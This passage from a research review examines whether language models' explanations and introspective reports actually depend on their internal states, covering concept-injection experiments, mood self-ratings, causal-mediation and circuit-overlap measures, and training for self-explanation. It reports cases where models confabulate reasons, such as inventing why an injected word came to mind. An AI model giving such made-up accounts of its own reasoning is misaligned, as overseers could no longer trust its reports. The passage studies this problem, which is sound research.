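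A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the concept, and reported an injection before first mentioning the word. The order matters because a model could infer the injection from what it has already written. Claude Opus 4.1 may have done this in one answer, where it denied noticing anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself.

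With the most effective layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model reported no injected thought but added that the ocean was calm, so the injected state had affected the wording of its report but not its answer. Explaining the set-up in advance helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

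Even these successes may bypass the state. A vector for "ocean" may incline the model to mention the ocean, and saying "yes, I detect an injected thought" gives it an opportunity to do so. The model would then say yes because of the injection but without having detected it. To test this, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It could then mention the ocean after either answer, but it still detected 18 percent of injections in 50 trials. Macar and colleagues tried a prompt that rewarded detection and penalized any mention of a concept. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. A tendency to mention the injected concept would not easily explain this result.

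It is harder to rule out that the injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was no, and the model didn't say yes more often. But counting answers can miss a push too weak to change a firm no. Macar and colleagues cite work by Godet, who measured the scores behind the answers in a Mistral model. The injection moved the scores about as far toward "yes" on the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as on the question about injections. Godet later found that the model could also detect injections above chance on a task without a yes-or-no answer, so a push toward "yes" can't fully explain the detection.

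### What the reports respond to

Even if a report depends on an injected state, that state may determine only a small part of the report's content. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models and concluded that the models detect that something is unusual but make up what it is. The models' wrong guesses had no conceptual relation to the injected word, and the most common one was "apple". A version of Claude Opus 4 that Lindsey tested also tended to name "apple" when it reported an injection on trials without one.

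The mechanism Macar and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B fits this division. Soon after the injection layer, a very large number of features each respond weakly to disturbances in particular directions. Together they suppress a smaller set of later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. When the researchers returned the gate features to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they also wrote the "yes" for the model, its success at naming the concept fell only from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. Detecting and naming thus rely largely on different parts of the network, so a test of one provides little evidence about the other.

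Singh and colleagues test whether models detect injections from their internal states. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's result, frequently labeled these trials as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. Llama chose "injection" too often, and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". The simplest reading is that the models were responding to something unusual, whatever its source.

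This doesn't show that the reports were ungrounded, because the obsessive prompt presumably also produced an unusual internal state. Singh and colleagues are looking for something stronger, a representation in the model that is about its other representations. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size, and would be reliable without having such a representation. That is a good argument against inferring metacognition from accuracy. But the rule would pass the test for internal counterfactual dependence, and it should, because its output does depend on the state.

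Their other experiment weakens claims of dependence more. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had derived labels from a model's own activations, shown the model some labeled examples, and found that it could predict the labels of new ones. The model seemed to be reading its own activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the input, using the token vectors from before the first layer, and these classifiers did as well as the model or better. When they broke the connection between the labels and the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy dropped almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label. They found the same in a study where models predicted how strongly they held a belief against contrary evidence. For one set of labels, Gemma 3 27B was right 48 percent of the time, while a classifier that saw only the two competing names, such as "Paris" and "Rome",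 was right 55 percent of the time.

Like the outsider, such a classifier tries to work out m from c and t. If it succeeds, a model's accurate report of m is no evidence that the model read m. An input-only baseline is therefore a simple way to check whether a purely observational study could show dependence.

### Reporting where the state changed

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that avoids several of these problems. The prompt lists ten words, each with a label. The researchers inject a concept at one of the ten words or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The text is the same in every case, and a push toward "yes" can't help. The researchers score only the first token of the answer, so the model has no text of its own to learn from. They also inject random directions of the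 same size. The table gives the results, in percent, when the labels are the digits 0 to 9.

| Model | Right position, concept injected | "None", nothing injected | Right position, random direction injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3 | 96.7 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6 | 70.0 | 6.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2 | 93.3 | 0.0 |

Averaged over six ways of labeling the words, the models identified the right position out of ten in 44 to 66 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent for guessing. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers first searched the vocabulary for the 300 concepts that the models located best, then tested on 100 of those. Still, the models' reports have ten possible values and track where the state was changed, so they are much stronger evidence of dependence than yes-or-no reports would be.

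The task of Zou and colleagues is also closer than Lindsey's to explaining a decision. Lindsey kept injecting while the model answered, so the disturbance was present at the positions where the model wrote its report. In the task of Zou and colleagues, the disturbance is at an earlier word, and attention has to carry the information forward, as it would have to carry m from the decision pass to the explanation pass.

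Zou and colleagues traced this to two groups of attention heads. Thirty-two "gate heads" in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which position it reports. The researchers combined gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position with router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The model named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent. Restoring the gate heads to their normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still supplied a position.

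The failure of random directions, which the researchers take as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, does count against one that responds to any sufficiently large disturbance. But a detector could still respond to any meaningful concept that is out of place, which would also explain why the models in Singh and colleagues' study confused injections with obsessive prompts. However, when Zou and colleagues replaced one of the ten words with the concept word and injected nothing, the models identified its position in at most 11 percent of trials. An odd word in the text was therefore not enough, at least in these smaller models.

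### When the question changes the state

All of this assumes that the state is still present when the model reports it. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this for ratings of mood. They held 100 conversations with each of eight models and, after every turn, asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. They compared the ratings with probes, which are directions in the activations that indicate how strongly a state is present. A probe for happiness, for example, separates the activations of a model told to act happy from those of one told to act sad.

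The question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point in the conversation when the user sent an ordinary message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as far. The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question. Even in the cases with a clear positive association, that state explained only 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings, whereas the state after the question explained 13.6 percent. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that part of this difference may be an artifact, because they took the later score from the same run of the network that produced the rating.

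Pushing the activations along the direction of a mood's probe nonetheless changed the model's rating of that mood as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and mood. But the rating was more closely associated with the probe for that mood than with the probe for any other in only 9 of the 32. A happiness rating can therefore depend on an internal state without measuring happiness well, and without depending on the state the model was in before it was asked.

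The same could happen with explanations. The question "Why did you choose B?" may lead the model to form a new view of the expert, and the explanation may then depend on that view. Intervening during the explanation pass would then change the explanation, and the model would seem to have access to its decision. The researcher therefore has to intervene only on what comes before the request for an explanation, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues and Afendulev and colleagues did.

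The wording around the question also matters. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) describes tests on three open models in which changing only the worked examples in the prompt, with the intervention held fixed, shifted the models' reports from one mechanism to another. If a report changes this easily while the state stays the same, testing with one prompt isn't enough to establish that the report depends on the state.

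### From a state to a reason

One of Lindsey's experiments comes close to the test with the answer held fixed. He gave the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations at the original sentence, before the reply, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident less often, although the transcript was the same. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the reply, didn't have this effect. The model's report that it meant to say the word evidently depended on an earlier internal state.

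The model also made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The true cause was the injection, which the model didn't mention. So the same reply combined a grounded statement that the word was intentional with a confabulated account of where the word came from.

The explanation "I followed the expert" is true only if m was 1 and m led to the answer. Suppose we rewire the artificial model so that the answer depends on s alone, but leave m and route 1 as they are. If c, t and s are all 1, the model answers B because of the evidence but reports that it followed the expert. When we set m to 0, the report changes and the answer stays at B, so the explanation passes the test for internal counterfactual dependence. It is still false, because m no longer influences the answer. To detect this, we would have to set m to 0 on an input where s is 0 and check whether the answer also changes.

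## Do the same interventions move the decision and the explanation?

To check that both the answer and the explanation depend on m, a researcher has to know where m is. We know this in the worked example because we built the model, but we usually don't know it in a real network. The criterion of causal mediation overlap avoids this requirement by intervening at every site in turn. The researcher records how much each intervention changes the answer and how much it changes the explanation, then compares the two records. If the explanation uses the same reasoning as the decision, the same sites should matter for both.

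### Mapping the effects

The method needs two prompts that lead to different outputs. Let x be the original prompt, x′ a version with a few words changed, and o the model's output on x, which can be either the answer or the explanation. If p(o | x) is the probability of o after x, the total effect of the change is

TE = p(o | x) − p(o | x′).

Patching the activation at position i and layer ℓ from the run on x into the run on x′ may restore some of this probability. The amount it restores is the indirect effect of that site:

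IE(i, ℓ) = p(o | x′; h(i, ℓ) ← value on x) − p(o | x′).

Suppose the model gives answer B a probability of 0.9 on x and 0.2 on x′, so the total effect is 0.7. If copying one activation raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.55, that site has an indirect effect of 0.35, half of the total. The indirect effects of all sites can add up to more than the total, because information that passes through several sites in sequence counts at each of them.

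Repeating this at every position and layer gives a map of effects for the answer. A second map shows the effects on the explanation, averaged over its tokens. The usual way to compare them is cosine similarity. If Aₖ and Eₖ are the effects of site k on the answer and the explanation, then

cos(A, E) = Σ AₖEₖ / (√Σ Aₖ² · √Σ Eₖ²).

This score is 1 if the two maps have the same proportions and 0 if no site affects both outputs. The overall size of the effects cancels out, which is useful because a single letter and a forty-word explanation respond on different scales. But for the same reason, a high score is not evidence that the explanation depends strongly on any of the sites.

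### Comparing the inputs

Early versions of the criterion considered only the words of the prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed in 2021 that input tokens that matter for a model's answer should also matter for its explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) turned this idea into a measure called CC-SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which give each input token's average contribution to an output when a random selection of the other tokens is present and the rest are masked. CC-SHAP computes these values for the answer and for each token of the explanation, and rescales each set so that its absolute values add up to 1. It then averages the explanation's values across its tokens and takes the cosine similarity between that average and the answer's values.

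In the worked example, suppose that c = t = 1 and s = 0, and that masking an input sets it to 0. Adding c changes the answer to B only if t is already present, which is true in half of the orders. The Shapley values of c, t and s are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The reports in routes 1 and 2 have the same values, so both routes score 1. In route 3, c gets all the credit, so the score is 0.71. CC-SHAP can detect a report that relies on the wrong inputs, but it can't distinguish reading m from recomputing it, because both depend on c and t in the same way.

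Parcalabescu and Frank argue that an explanation can be faithful only if the input tokens contribute to it much as they contribute to the answer. The overdetermined case, where c, t and s are all 1, suggests this is too strict. The answer depends mostly on the evidence, with Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for c, t and s, while the values for route 1's report are still 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The cosine similarity falls to 0.33, although the report reads m and gives its value correctly. Parcalabescu and Frank could reply that the report is incomplete because it omits the evidence, but explanations often pick out one cause among several, and such an explanation should depend on different inputs from the answer.

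Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on 100 examples from each of five tasks and measured low scores. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, CC-SHAP scores for post hoc explanations ranged from −0.11 to 0.18. They call the result self-consistency rather than faithfulness because, when the outputs agree, the pathways that produce the answer and the explanation "may not even share parameters".

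Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested CC-SHAP on cases where they knew the right explanation. They gave two copies of a model different false beliefs, for example that the capital of France is Berlin for one copy and London for the other. Both copies should deny that Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. A good measure should score the explanation that fits a copy's own belief above the one that fits the other copy's.

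Across four tasks and two models, CC-SHAP ranked between 34.5 and 89.8 percent of the pairs of post hoc explanations correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Both extremes come from a task about analogies, one from each model, and implanting beliefs worked least well on that task. It worked best on fact-checking questions like the one about Paris, where CC-SHAP ranked 55.4 percent of pairs correctly for one model and 54.0 percent for the other.

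### Causal Faithfulness

Two computations can depend on the same words and still process them differently. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, therefore compared maps of token positions and layers, which they made by activation patching. Their measure, Causal Faithfulness, is

CaF = 1 − D(E, A),

where D is the cosine distance between the two maps. Since cosine distance is itself one minus cosine similarity, CaF is simply the cosine similarity of the maps.

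To make the second prompt, they replaced a few tokens with the same number of others so that the right answer changed. In ComVE, a test of common sense, they swapped an illogical statement for a logical one. They preferred this to masking words or adding random noise to the activations, which can give the model an input unlike anything it was trained on. Adding noise made Gemma-2-2B-chat give the two possible answers similar probabilities, as if it could no longer do the task, whereas replacing tokens changed which answer it gave the higher probability.

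They also report that patching gave the replaced words more weight than the rest of the statement in nearly 95 percent of cases. Shapley values did so in only 12 percent of the cases with the altered statement. This comparison favors patching, however, because patching copies activations between two statements that differ only in those words.

The main experiment covered six Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each in a base version and a chat version trained to follow instructions. Every model answered 100 questions from each of three benchmarks and then explained its answers. The chat version had a higher CaF score than the base version of the same size in all nine comparisons. On ComVE, CaF was 0.51 for the largest chat model, 0.39 for the largest base model and −0.06 for the smallest base model. For the largest chat model on ComVE, the answer and the explanation were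 more similar in which words mattered than in which layers mattered. The score was 0.61 when Yeo and colleagues combined the layers and compared only token positions, and 0.46 when they compared only layers.

It is hard to say whether 0.51 is high. Restoring the replaced tokens should bring back part of any output that depends on the question, so some overlap comes from the choice of prompts alone. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, these tokens often had larger effects than the option the model chose, especially on the explanation. As Eftekharizadeh warns, inserting an activation from another run can also change an output regardless of the information it carries, so an effect map needs null controls.

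Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how plausible explanations were, and found that models with higher CaF tended to get higher ratings. They advise caution because the sample was small. Larger chat models did better on both measures, so general ability could explain the relationship even if plausibility and shared reasoning aren't linked.

### Scoring the four routes

We can apply the same measure to the worked example by copying one variable at a time from a run with c = 1 into a run with c = 0, keeping t = 1 and s = 0 in both. In the first run, the model answers B and every route produces the explanation "I followed the expert". In the second, the model answers A and no route produces that explanation. A variable has an effect of 1 on an output if copying it changes that output to the first run's, and 0 otherwise.

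Copying c makes m equal to 1 and changes the answer to B. Copying t or s does nothing because both have the same value in the two runs. Copying m also changes the answer, but copying m′, the separate copy that only route 2 uses, does not. The effects on the decision over the sites (c, t, s, m, m′) are therefore (1, 0, 0, 1, 0).

| How the model reports | Effects on the report | Cosine similarity with the decision | Same, with the answer held at A |
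|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1: reads m | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Route 2: recomputes m′ | (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Route 3: reads c | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Route 4: reads the answer | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | no effects |

Route 4 scores perfectly even though it confabulates its report from the answer alone. Any intervention that changes the answer also changes the report, so the two maps must match. Route 3 is wrong on two of the eight inputs but scores higher than route 2, which is always right. Both routes share the effect of c with the decision, but route 2 also has an effect at m′, which lowers its score.

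Holding the answer at A while measuring the effects on the report removes all of route 4's effects and leaves the other routes unchanged. Route 4's cosine similarity is then undefined, because the formula divides by zero. In a real network, small accidental effects would remain and could produce almost any score, so researchers should report the size of the effects as well as their similarity. Yeo and colleagues generated each explanation with the model's answer in the prompt, but keeping that text fixed would not exclude a route through which the network's preference for the answer affects the explanation.

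Route 3 is easier to expose with a different pair of runs. If the second run has c = 1, t = 0 and s = 0, the two runs differ only in whether the expert is in the relevant field. Route 3 then reports following the expert in both runs, and no patch changes that report. Testing several pairs, with the runs in each pair differing in different inputs, is therefore much more informative than testing one.

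The measure also doesn't depend on whether the explanation's claims are true. A route that reads m but always reports the opposite scores 1, because copying m still restores the first run's report. So although the measure's name includes the word "faithfulness", a high CaF doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

### Introspective coupling

Training can bring a model's explanations closer to its behavior, and a recent experiment used overlap to investigate how. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to predict how their answers would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and they used three tasks:

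- the multiple-choice questions that Li and colleagues used, where the cue is the hint;
- moral judgments of stories from the online forum Reddit, where the cue is an instruction that frames the story in the first or third person;
- requests that a model might refuse, where the cue is a description of the user's role.

The training labels came from the original model's answers with and without the cue, and never changed. But training on explanations can also change how a model answers questions, which makes such labels out of date. To limit this, Guo and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original behavior:

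loss = explanation error + λ · KL(original behavior ‖ current behavior).

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 1, behavior still drifted somewhat. On the hint task, the model in training matched the original model's answers both with and without the hint in about 86 percent of cases, compared with about 54 percent with no penalty.

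Because of this drift, the original and current behavior sometimes called for different explanations. In those cases, the trained model's explanations matched its current behavior 79 percent of the time on the hint task, 82 percent on moral judgments and 63 percent on refusals, even though the original model had supplied its labels. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Without the penalty, the trained model explained the original model better than itself.

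The changed model explained its own behavior correctly about 88 percent of the time, but did worse at explaining the original model's behavior. The new behavior may have been easier to explain. To test this, the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the changed model's behavior and explanations. The copy's explanations matched the changed model's behavior 78.5 percent of the time, about as well as the changed model had explained the original. The new behavior was therefore no easier for an outsider to learn.

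The behavior may also have moved toward the explanations, since the explanation training itself caused the drift, but a further experiment makes this unlikely to account for the whole result. Guo and colleagues trained a model to answer nonsense questions, such as which label a fictional classification gives to a "sorvian crystal", while training it to explain only its answers to ordinary questions. The model then correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint on 90.5 percent of the nonsense questions it had learned and 79.8 percent of new ones. A model without the nonsense training predicted these answers only at chance. The explanations evidently drew on what the model had learned about answering the questions.

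#### When coupling appears

Guo and colleagues suspected that coupling requires the labels to agree with the model's behavior throughout training. To test this, they generated new labels at every step, a fixed share of which matched the model's current behavior. Coupling appeared when at least 70 percent matched. At 60 percent or below, the model became poor at explaining both itself and the original. In all of these runs, the model behaved like the original only about half the time, so its agreement with the labels mattered more than its agreement with the original.

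The threshold of about 0.7 does not hold in every setting. Qwen also showed coupling when its labels came entirely from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although the two models' labels agreed on only 53 percent of examples. Its accuracy at explaining itself fell from 88 to 69 percent, but it still described its own behavior better than Llama's. The threshold experiment also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times the usual one, because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate. In another test, higher learning rates made behavior drift further and widened the advantage for self-explanation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Guo and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

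### What a correlation of 0.89 can show

Guo and colleagues propose that the computation that reports the behavior learns to reuse the computation that produces it. They tested this on the hint task with pairs of questions that had the same hint but different answers. In each pair, the hint had changed the model's answer to one question and not to the other. They copied activations from one question to the other at the tokens of the hint, once while the model answered and once while it predicted the effect of removing the hint. They measured each effect as a normalized logit difference:

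NLD = (z_patched − z_target) / (z_source − z_target).

Here z is the logit, the score the network gives an output before converting scores to probabilities. The source run supplies the activation, and the target run receives it. An NLD of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's output.

Across layers and tokens, the effects on the answer and the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. A correlation is the cosine similarity of two maps after subtracting each map's average. Guo and colleagues conclude that the answer and the explanation use the same activations.

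However, the explanation prompt contains the same question, so the two outputs may depend on the same activations without sharing any later reasoning. The hint's text is identical within a pair, so a patch at its tokens can only transfer information from the different questions before it. Suppose it transfers information about which option is right. Both outputs could then change, because the decision pass uses this information to choose an answer and the explanation pass may use it to answer the question again without the hint, as in route 2.

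In the worked example, if we patch only the inputs c, t and s, the effects on the decision are (1, 0, 0), and so are the effects on the reports of all four routes. The correlation with the decision is therefore perfect for every route. Patching m as well separates route 1 from route 2. In a real network, though, the model may complete the decisive step after the question ends, at positions that this experiment did not patch.

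The lower correlations in the other two models show that a shared question is not enough to produce a correlation of 0.89. But they don't show whether the trained model reads an earlier result or computes it again. Before training, Qwen correctly predicted the effect of removing a cue in only 14 to 18 percent of cases, so there was little reason to expect its explanations to change with its answers. The model trained without the penalty had learned to explain behavior that was no longer its own. Any training that teaches a model to predict its current behavior should raise the correlation in either case.

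A second measurement gave less clear results. Guo and colleagues compared the explanation with the model's answer to the question without the hint, which the explanation is supposed to predict. Both outputs moved together when they patched from questions where the hint had mattered into questions where it had not, but not when they patched in the opposite direction. They can't explain the asymmetry, and they note that this measurement is noisier because the patched tokens differ between the two prompts.

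In the main experiment, the two questions in a pair always differed in the model's answer as well as in whether the hint had changed it. A model that predicts a change whenever it favors the hinted option would therefore do well on most of these pairs, much as route 4 does by reading the answer. A stricter test would pair two questions on which the model chooses the hinted option, once because of the hint and once because it would have chosen that option anyway. A patch that changed the explanation but not the answer would then carry information about why the model chose that answer.

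## Do the decision and the explanation run on the same components?

Guo and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that the same activations affect a model's answer and its explanation. Different parts of the network may still process those activations. The shared-circuit criterion requires that the attention heads, feed-forward networks and connections that matter for the decision also matter for the explanation. It tests the *same weights* sense of "the same reasoning".

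### Finding a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its attention heads and feed-forward networks, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that can take its output as input. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, has 32,491 edges.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, illustrate the search for a circuit with verb agreement. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". The researcher replaces one edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". If the preference for "are" changes by more than a chosen threshold, the edge belongs to the circuit.

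Testing every edge this way is slow, so many studies estimate the effects by attribution patching. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is

effect(u, v) ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient ∇ᵥL describes how the model's error L on the task responds to small changes in the input of v. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every edge. The estimate fails where the gradient happens to be flat, so Hanna and colleagues average it over several blends of the two prompts. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest scores.

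The last step is to check that the circuit can do the task. The researcher runs the clean prompts again, with corrupted values on every edge outside the circuit C, and computes

F(C) = (performance with C − performance when corrupted) / (performance of the full model − performance when corrupted).

Researchers call F the circuit's faithfulness, which has nothing to do with whether an explanation is true. A common target is 0.85.

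### Scoring the overlap

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

One measure of overlap between the decision and explanation circuits is the number of nodes or edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Another is the cosine similarity of the two tasks' attribution scores, which needs no cutoff. Researchers can also test transfer by running one task through the other task's circuit and computing F.

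In the worked example, suppose one component computes c AND t, another computes m OR s, and a third writes the report. The decision's circuit is then {AND, OR}. Route 2 has two rows because the model could run the AND component again or run a separate copy, AND′. The last column adds three general components that the model needs for any text.

| How the model reports | Components behind the report | IoU with the decision | IoU with general components added |
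|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1: reads m | AND, Report | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Route 2: recomputes m′ with the same weights | AND, Report | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Route 2: recomputes m′ with a separate copy | AND′, Report | 0 | 0.43 |
| Route 3: reads c | Report | 0 | 0.50 |
| Route 4: reads the answer, which we hold fixed | Report | 0 | 0.50 |

Route 1 has the same score as the version of route 2 that reuses the AND component, so overlap can't distinguish reading a stored result from computing it again with the same weights. Both score only 0.33, because the decision and the report each need a component of their own. Including the general components raises every score, and routes 3 and 4 reach 0.50 even though they share none of the decision's reasoning. If we let the answer vary, route 4 scores highest, at 0.67 without the general components, for the same reason that it scored perfectly on the effect maps.

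### Circuits that serve more than one task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reported early evidence that a model can reuse a circuit in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They gave GPT2-Medium two tasks. In one, the model read that Matthew and Robert were at school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it had to name the recipient, "Matthew". In the other, it read a list of three colored objects and had to give the color of one.

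Both circuits began with heads that detect a repeated word and ended with "mover" heads that copy a word from the prompt. They differed in the middle, where inhibition heads directed the mover heads away from the repeated name on the name task, and other heads directed them toward the object in question on the color task. When Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2 percent of heads, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78 percent.

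The researchers then used what they had learned from the name circuit to improve the model's performance on the color task, where it was right only 49.6 percent of the time. The inhibition heads were active on that task, but they spread their signal over all the colors. Adjusting four heads to behave as they did on the name task raised accuracy to 93.7 percent, and the mover heads responded as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than the 78 percent overlap, because it shows that the shared heads interact in the same way on both tasks.

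The percentage varies between models. Among the ten most important heads for each task, five were the same in GPT2-Large and none were the same in the still larger GPT2-XL. But several heads in GPT2-XL worked as mover heads on both tasks. Tasks with little in common can also share components. GPT2-Medium used 18 components to predict a year later than a given one, and three of these were also in the name circuit.

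Hanna and colleagues examined how well overlap predicts transfer across nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Every pair of circuits had a node IoU of at least 0.25, but the edge IoU was often only 0.05 to 0.15. Overlap and transfer correlated at more than 0.8, mainly because transfer failed when overlap was very low and succeeded when it was very high. Intermediate overlap predicted transfer poorly. For example, the circuit for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task.

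One reason is that a large circuit is more likely to contain what another task needs. A long explanation probably needs a larger circuit than a one-letter answer, so the explanation's circuit might perform the decision well even if the decision's circuit could not produce the explanation. Another reason is that IoU counts every edge equally, although a few edges, such as the one from the input to the first feed-forward network, are often crucial.

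### What later comparisons found

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, extended the comparison to ten tasks and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The median edge IoU was 0.11. Every feed-forward network in a model appeared in all of that model's circuits. Removing the edges common to all circuits cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median IoU only to 0.10.

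The measured overlap can also depend on how many top-ranked neurons are compared. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for arithmetic in symbols, code and word problems. As more neurons were included, the overlap among the three sets rose to a peak and then fell, because the lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one format.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found that the cutoff also affects transfer. When they kept the top 2.5 percent of edges in Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3" in words could also calculate the result reasonably well. They suspect that this fixed percentage included edges that spelling doesn't need. In Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits transferred less well to other tasks when they kept only as many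 edges as each task required.

Cosine similarity avoids the cutoff but depends on accurate attribution scores. When Hanna and colleagues tried it on edge scores in pilot experiments, all pairs of circuits came out nearly alike. They suggest that attribution patching ranks edges well but estimates the size of their effects poorly.

Two tasks may also share only the steps that produce the output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", and acknowledges that the shared heads may process the answer rather than evaluate the evidence. An explanation that begins "I chose B because" has a similar problem, since it and the decision both produce the letter B.

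Low overlap is ambiguous as well. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that performs the name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. Each circuit chose the right name every time with the rest of the network switched off, yet the two shared only 96 of 2,351 edges, an IoU of 4.1 percent, which is close to chance. Removing either circuit reduced accuracy to about 46 percent, no better than guessing between the two names, so neither was just a backup. If one task can have two such different circuits, a low IoU between the circuits for a decision and its explanation is weak evidence that the two work differently.

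Overlap is more informative when researchers compare it across models or conditions. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on the same sums written in digits and in words. The researchers took the top 1 percent of units for each format as its circuit, then measured how much the circuit for each language overlapped with the one for digits. The overlap averaged 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian, while two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.005. Accuracy declined in the same order, and models with more overlap were better at sums in English, with a correlation of 0.75. But de Varda and colleagues point out that knowing which units two formats share does not show what procedure those units carry out.

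### Learning preferences without learning to report them

Atkinson and colleagues used such a comparison to study self-reports. They needed models that made equally good decisions but differed in how accurately they reported the reasons, so they trained models on the preferences of 100 fictitious characters. One character was Gregor Samsa choosing a washing machine. Each had five hidden weights, drawn at random, for attributes such as price and noise. If pᵢ is the weight of attribute i and xᵢ is its value for an option, the character's value for the option is

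U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ),

where minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of the attribute's range. In training, the models saw pairs of options and learned to pick the one with the higher value. They never saw the weights or practiced reporting them. The researchers trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model.

The researchers inferred the weights a model was using from its choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. Decision performance is the correlation between the inferred weights and the character's true weights. Report accuracy is the correlation between the reported and the inferred weights. Because the true weights are random, a model can't get them right by guessing what people usually want.

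Qwen3-32B learned to decide long before it learned to report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its decision performance was 0.82 and its report accuracy was 0.25. After 3,000 steps, decision performance had risen only to 0.92, but report accuracy had reached 0.83. Smaller Qwen models learned to decide about as well, but their reports did not become similarly accurate. The reports of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models were even negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't fully explain.

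#### Where the preferences are stored

To find out what changed between the two checkpoints, the researchers removed the adapter's contribution one layer after another. The later checkpoint responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the first one did. A component at layer 40 cannot use a preference that enters the computation at layer 49. The researchers suggest that training moved the preferences to earlier layers, where the model's existing components for putting knowledge into words could use them.

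They tested this on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and did not report accurately when they trained all of them. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate. Having fewer trainable weights doesn't explain the improvement, because training only later layers left the accuracy near zero or negative. An accurate reporter based on Gemma 4 31B also stored its preferences early, although in that model the ability to report did not lag behind the ability to decide.

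### Comparing decisions and reports in 32 pairs of adapters

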